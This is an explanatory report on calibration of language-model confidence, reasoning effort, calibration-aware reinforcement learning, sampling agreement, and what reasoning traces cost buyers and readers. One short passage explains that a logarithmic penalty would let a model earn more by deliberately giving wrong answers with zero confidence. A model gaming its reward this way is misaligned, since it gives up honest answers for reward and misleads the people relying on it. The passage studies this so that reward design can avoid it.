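Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. If longer reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.30 to 0.10, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. If longer reasoning instead leaves accuracy at 60% and raises confidence to 95%, ECE rises to 0.35. This fits the contrast between GPQA, where a model can work out an answer by reasoning, and SimpleQA, where reasoning can rarely supply a missing fact.

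Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 11 models. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The researchers also asked the models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They compared these stated chances with the true ones from official life tables. The reasoning models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. The models did not come in matched pairs, so training differences other than reasoning may explain part of this gap.

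The studies also disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while the other two studies varied how much the same model reasoned. Reasoning that considers alternatives can improve calibration even if extending it adds little, as the experiment with "Wait" also suggests.

Outside information can improve calibration even when more reasoning cannot. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its average overestimate fell from 0.265 to 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 3. Some of this improvement, like the gain in accuracy, may come from searches that found the published confidence level. A model with access to outside information can still be poorly calibrated if it misreads its sources or fails to find the relevant passage.

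### Results from 2026

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, even when the model has evidence to work from. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. With clearly presented evidence, it gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence, including the 21 wrong ones. With buried evidence, it gave only five answers less than 90% confidence, and four of those were wrong. Low confidence was a good warning, but 22 of the 26 mistakes came without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated with clear evidence and slightly overconfident with buried evidence.

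Two studies varied reasoning effort within a model. One, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 on 200 private multiple-choice questions at three effort levels. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort, so the improvement came from the first increase. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so this may not mean that the model judged its own answers better.

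In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities such as the prevalence of health conditions and gave a range for each. At higher reasoning effort they gave wider ranges, but these did not contain the true value significantly more often (*p* = 0.25).

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Confidence was often more accurate afterwards. On logic problems, however, Claude's confidence became less accurate on average (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and less useful for choosing which answers to check (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695).

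More capable models are not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 15 models, at 82.7%, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best reported Brier score (0.103). But five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model on a test of reasoning about proofs but had an expected calibration error of 0.27, more than twice GPT-5.2's. All these results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

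### Training models to state accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it never penalises overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

| Answer | Stated confidence | Ordinary reward | Reward with the penalty |
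|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 95% | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0 | −0.09 |
| Right | 30% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Right | 95% | 1 | 0.9975 |

The penalty for a confident error is therefore ten times that for a hesitant one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.36 if the model's stated confidence is 60%, but 0.20 if it is 100%. In general, if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is also $p$, and it then equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

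Some other penalties would remove that reason. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model may do better by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. With that penalty, the answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn about −0.07 on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

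Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Compared with the ordinary reward, training with the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%, but cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, average ECE rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 with the ordinary reward, but fell to 0.21 with the penalty.

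They also tested how much of this came from having the model reason about its uncertainty. In this experiment, the reward mattered much more than the extra reasoning. The model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 on the original task without that reasoning. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The method still left a high ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify one cause in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before such training, the three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence for fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so it can rarely reward low confidence.

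Their remedy is to first show the model examples with a wide range of confidence levels. The original model writes 50 answers to each question. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. With Damani and colleagues' reward, adding this stage lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

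### Agreement between answers

A reader can also judge how reliable an answer is by asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with stated confidence in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The paper's combined score is the mean of the share of samples that gave the most common answer and the average confidence stated in those samples.

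Suppose two attempts at the cafeteria problem both give the answer 9, with 90% and 80% confidence. Agreement is 100% and average confidence is 85%, so the combined score is the average of the two, 92.5%. If one attempt gives 9 and the other gives 3, both with 90% confidence, agreement is 50% and the combined score is 70%. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Method | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
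|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining the two signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. The signals probably catch different mistakes, since a model can be confident in each of two conflicting answers. Going from two samples to eight raised the AUROC of the combined signals by only another 0.02 to 0.04.

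The method was much weaker in law, where the combined AUROC was 0.654 with two samples. Like majority voting, it fails when all the samples share a mistake, and it needs answers that are easy to compare.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbot users often see no confidence score and have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost this way. They had 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which was hidden from participants and calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

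The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, much as people who saw reasoning traces in the logic experiment overestimated their own scores. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of internal confidence, so the gap in AUROC may differ in ordinary use.

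The team then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones.

When an explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. However, the researchers selected these cases after collecting the data, instead of giving a new group matched explanations from the start.

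When the wording matched the model's confidence, people made better estimates, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer, and they could not look answers up or ask an expert.

None of the three models was a reasoning model, and even the long explanations were much shorter than most reasoning traces, so the experiment does not show how people would judge confidence from a trace of several thousand words. But it gives readers good reason not to treat length as a sign of reliability, and to ask the model for a numerical confidence instead of guessing it from the answer's tone.

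## What the extra reasoning costs, and who pays

Extra reasoning uses more of the developer's computing power, makes the buyer pay more and wait longer, and takes up the reader's attention. For a single answer, the burden on the reader is usually the largest by far, because a trace that costs less than a dollar to generate can take half an hour to read.

### Prices and energy

Companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Reasoning tokens count as output. The prices below, in US dollars, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

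| Model | Million input tokens | Million output tokens | Trace of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

OpenAI explains that a higher effort setting doesn't change the price per token, but it can raise the bill because the model writes more. Buyers pay for the extra text even when they can't read it. Google, for example, includes thinking tokens in its output price but withholds the raw trace.

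Prices are only a rough guide to what the developer spends on computation. Google's output price for one of its Flash models will double from $3.75 to $7.50 per million tokens on January 1, 2027, though the model will not change. Google also offers that model free within limits, and pays for all the computation when it does.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's price page lists the energy used per query, but the prices imply a loose upper limit. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 10 cents that OpenAI charges for 10,000 Sol tokens would buy one kilowatt-hour. A trace of that length must use less than that unless OpenAI sells it for less than the electricity costs. The true figure is probably far lower, since the price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

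### Waiting for an answer

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs models on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests covering knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The figures below come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
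| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

The times per task are much longer than a typical chat question would take. The index includes jobs such as changing the code of a real software project, graded on whether its maintainer would accept the change (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Newer models may also be quicker, since OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

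The last column gives a rough idea of trace length. At max effort, Astra produced about 45 tokens a second, so a wait of 200 seconds means about 9,000 tokens. At low effort, the same calculation gives about 150 tokens. Both are probably slight overestimates, because the wait includes the time the model takes to read the question.

Someone whose time is worth $60 an hour loses about $3.30 if they do nothing else during those 200 seconds. The 9,000 tokens cost only 45 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens.

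This makes paying for speed more reasonable. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's speed as 103 tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens take about 97 seconds. Fast mode could save 58 of those seconds, worth 97 cents to the same user, for an extra 40 cents. A user who can wait can instead get a discount from OpenAI, which takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

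### The reader's time

A trace of 10,000 tokens contains about 7,500 words. At 250 words a minute, it takes 30 minutes to read, which costs $30 if the reader's time costs $60 an hour. The trace itself costs 10 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and 40 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so reading it costs 300 times as much as the trace with Sol and 75 times as much with the other two.

The estimate assumes people read a trace as quickly as ordinary prose. Checking each step would take longer, and a trace full of abandoned approaches may take even longer.

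Records of agents' work can also cost far more to read than to produce. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of 27,000 output tokens per index task at max effort, at $3.26 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000, at $7.63. If all the output were prose, reading it would take about 81 minutes for Astra and nearly four hours for Fable. At a dollar a minute, the reader's time would cost $81 and $234.

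Few people read that much, so most users avoid the cost by not reading the record. The model can then cost more than the user's time. At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 costs an average of 26.54 dollars per task on the newer version of the index, partly because it reads about 100 tokens for every one it writes. A user who spends ten minutes on its final report spends 10 dollars' worth of time, less than half of what the model cost.

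### When a check pays

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

$$p \times d \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check catches the error, $L$ the loss avoided by catching it and $C$ the cost of the check. The figures in this table are invented, with time again valued at a dollar a minute.

| Check | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ (dollars) | Expected saving (dollars) | $C$ (dollars) |
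|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a cake recipe with another one | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Look up a legal citation and read the passage | 5% | 90% | 5,000 | 225 | 20 |
| Compare a drug dose with the official label | 1% | 95% | 100,000 | 950 | 3 |

Checking the recipe would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 62.5%. The threshold would be about 1 in 225 for the legal citation and about 1 in 32,000 for the drug dose. Whether to check depends on the stakes rather than the subject, so a recipe for someone with a severe nut allergy needs the same care as a drug dose.

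The person who checks an answer may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A pharmacist spends the three minutes checking, but the patient bears most of the harm if an error gets through. If $L$ included only the pharmacist's own losses, the rule would lead to too little checking.

A check can also wrongly reject a right answer. If this happens to a share $f$ of right answers and costs $F$ each time, the condition becomes

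$$p \times d \times L > C + (1-p) \times f \times F.$$

For the drug dose, $F$ might include the harm from a delay in treatment.

The value of $d$ depends on how the reader checks, and it may be small for reading a trace. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam answers, people accepted about the same share of wrong answers with a raw trace as without one. Taken at face value, this result means the trace added almost nothing to $d$, so spending half an hour reading it to catch errors would not be worthwhile, however large the loss. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives a reason to prefer a direct check, such as reading the drug's label, when one exists.

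### Do people check more when checking is cheap?

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people follow something like this rule without calculating it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when higher payments raised $L$ and, on the largest mazes, when a highlighted path lowered $C$.

Fernandes and colleagues set out to test whether this account extends to reasoning traces, treating the full trace as an explanation that takes a lot of effort to use. They say the theory predicts that effortful explanations reduce overreliance, but the maze results suggest the opposite, since explanations helped when they made checking easier. If that is right, a long trace should give little protection against wrong advice. People who saw full traces scored lower, which is consistent with this, although those traces also came from a different model.

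Participants reported little extra effort. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 43.9 with answers alone, 45.2 with full traces and 45.6 with summaries, and the differences were not significant. One explanation is that people skimmed the traces instead of checking them.

Sessions took longer when people saw the reasoning, averaging 51 minutes with full traces and 59 with summaries, compared with 43 with answers alone. At a dollar a minute, the summaries would have cost each person an extra 16 dollars for no improvement in score. But people in both trace groups had to answer extra questions about the reasoning after every problem, which accounts for some of the added time.

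An experiment with links by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also supports the theory. Links made factual answers easier to check and reduced agreement with wrong ones, yet most participants never opened a link. People can skip even easy checks, perhaps because they underestimate $p$ when an answer sounds confident.

### Diminishing and negative returns

On the Intelligence Index, most of GPT-6 Astra's gain from reasoning came at the lower effort levels. Going from low to medium effort added 9 points for 7.9 million extra tokens, while going from xhigh to max added 2 points for 22 million, about a twelfth of the gain per token.

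The Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the average cost per task at $1.42 with low effort and $6.24 with max effort. If an index point is treated as one more correct task in a hundred, which is only roughly true because the index combines several tests, each additional success costs about $34. Including the time of someone who waits the 16 extra minutes per task raises that to about $149.

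Switching models may be better value than changing the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. At low effort, Astra still costs more per task than Sol and scores 14 points lower.

More reasoning sometimes lowers the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a benchmark in which a model must work out how to act in unfamiliar environments.

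| Effort | Model keeps only its own notes | Software preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, 49,791 dollars | 96.7%, 23,457 dollars |
| low | 17.5%, 38,166 dollars | 98.0%, 21,298 dollars |
| medium | 38.6%, 48,090 dollars | 98.4%, 19,285 dollars |
| high | 54.8%, 40,705 dollars | 99.9%, 18,817 dollars |
| xhigh | 59.3%, 37,317 dollars | 98.4%, 18,147 dollars |
| max | 62.7%, 26,098 dollars | 98.6%, 17,332 dollars |

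Max effort cost the least in both set-ups, probably because a model that thinks longer before each action needs fewer actions. Preserving earlier reasoning mattered much more than increasing effort. Astra scored 98.0% at low effort with its reasoning preserved and 62.7% at max effort without it. In the set-up with notes only, a little reasoning was worse than none, but it is unclear from the scores alone why.

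Extra reasoning may add very little on questions that depend on knowledge. In Lacombe and colleagues' test on climate statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 45.0% accuracy with its best reasoning budget. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that did not reason at length, scored the same. A classifier with only 355 million parameters, trained on similar statements, reached 53.7%, higher than any reasoning model without search. Longer reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident.

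A web search would often be a better use of the money. OpenAI charges one cent per search, plus the usual input price for the text that the search returns. One cent also buys 1,000 reasoning tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol, but reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Maximum effort doesn't stop models from guessing, either. Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge includes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. At max effort, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for Sol.

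### Deciding how long to think

In principle, a model should keep reasoning as long as the expected benefit outweighs the added token cost and delay. Neither the model nor the user can know that benefit exactly, but if the answer is easy to check, the user can start with little reasoning and pay for more only when the answer fails.

If GPT-6 Astra completes 43% of tasks at low effort and a perfect check identifies the failures, running every task at low effort and repeating the other 57% at max effort would cost an average of $4.98 per task (1.42 + 0.57 × 6.24). Running everything at max effort costs $6.24 per task, so the saving is $1.26. That saving disappears if the extra checking takes more than about 75 seconds of a person's time. The approach could be worthwhile when a program can check code by running tests, but probably not when a person has to read a legal argument.

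### Solving, checking or writing up

Once a model has an answer, a buyer can spend more tokens on trying the problem again, looking for errors or writing a clearer solution.

The written solution seems to be the best thing to spend money on if it saves the reader even a little time. At 40 dollars per million tokens, 500 extra tokens cost 2 cents, the same as 1.2 seconds of a reader's time at 60 dollars an hour. But reading those tokens takes about 90 seconds, so they save time only if they replace a longer search through the trace or the sources. Training a model to write checkable solutions can also lower its accuracy, an effect called the legibility tax, though rewriting a finished solution largely avoids this.

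A write-up's content matters more than its polish. Zhu, Truong and colleagues found in tests that noting where alternative attempts disagreed helped raters more reliably than a clearer style did. A write-up can also be too short. On a test about software code, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol because it was more likely to omit key facts.

Examining a critic's warnings can cost more than producing them. In the earlier example, a critic reviews 100 pieces of code and flags 36, of which 16 contain a real bug. If each review uses 10,000 Sol tokens, the critic costs 10 dollars in all. If a programmer needs five minutes to examine each warning, that work costs 180 dollars, 100 of them spent on false alarms. The total is about 12 dollars per bug found, which is a good price for catching a bug that would have stopped a payment system but too much for a misspelt label.

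Asking the model the same question twice avoids some of this work if a program can compare the answers. Results from Del, Kängsepp and colleagues suggest that two attempts give most of the benefit if the comparison also uses the model's stated confidence.

These results come from different models, tasks and readers, so they cannot establish how to divide a fixed token budget. To find out, researchers would need to give one model the same number of tokens in each condition, vary whether it spends them on solving, checking or writing up, and measure how accurately and quickly people judge the answers. They would also need to count the errors in the answers people accept, since a method that saves reading time by making people less careful could look like the most efficient.
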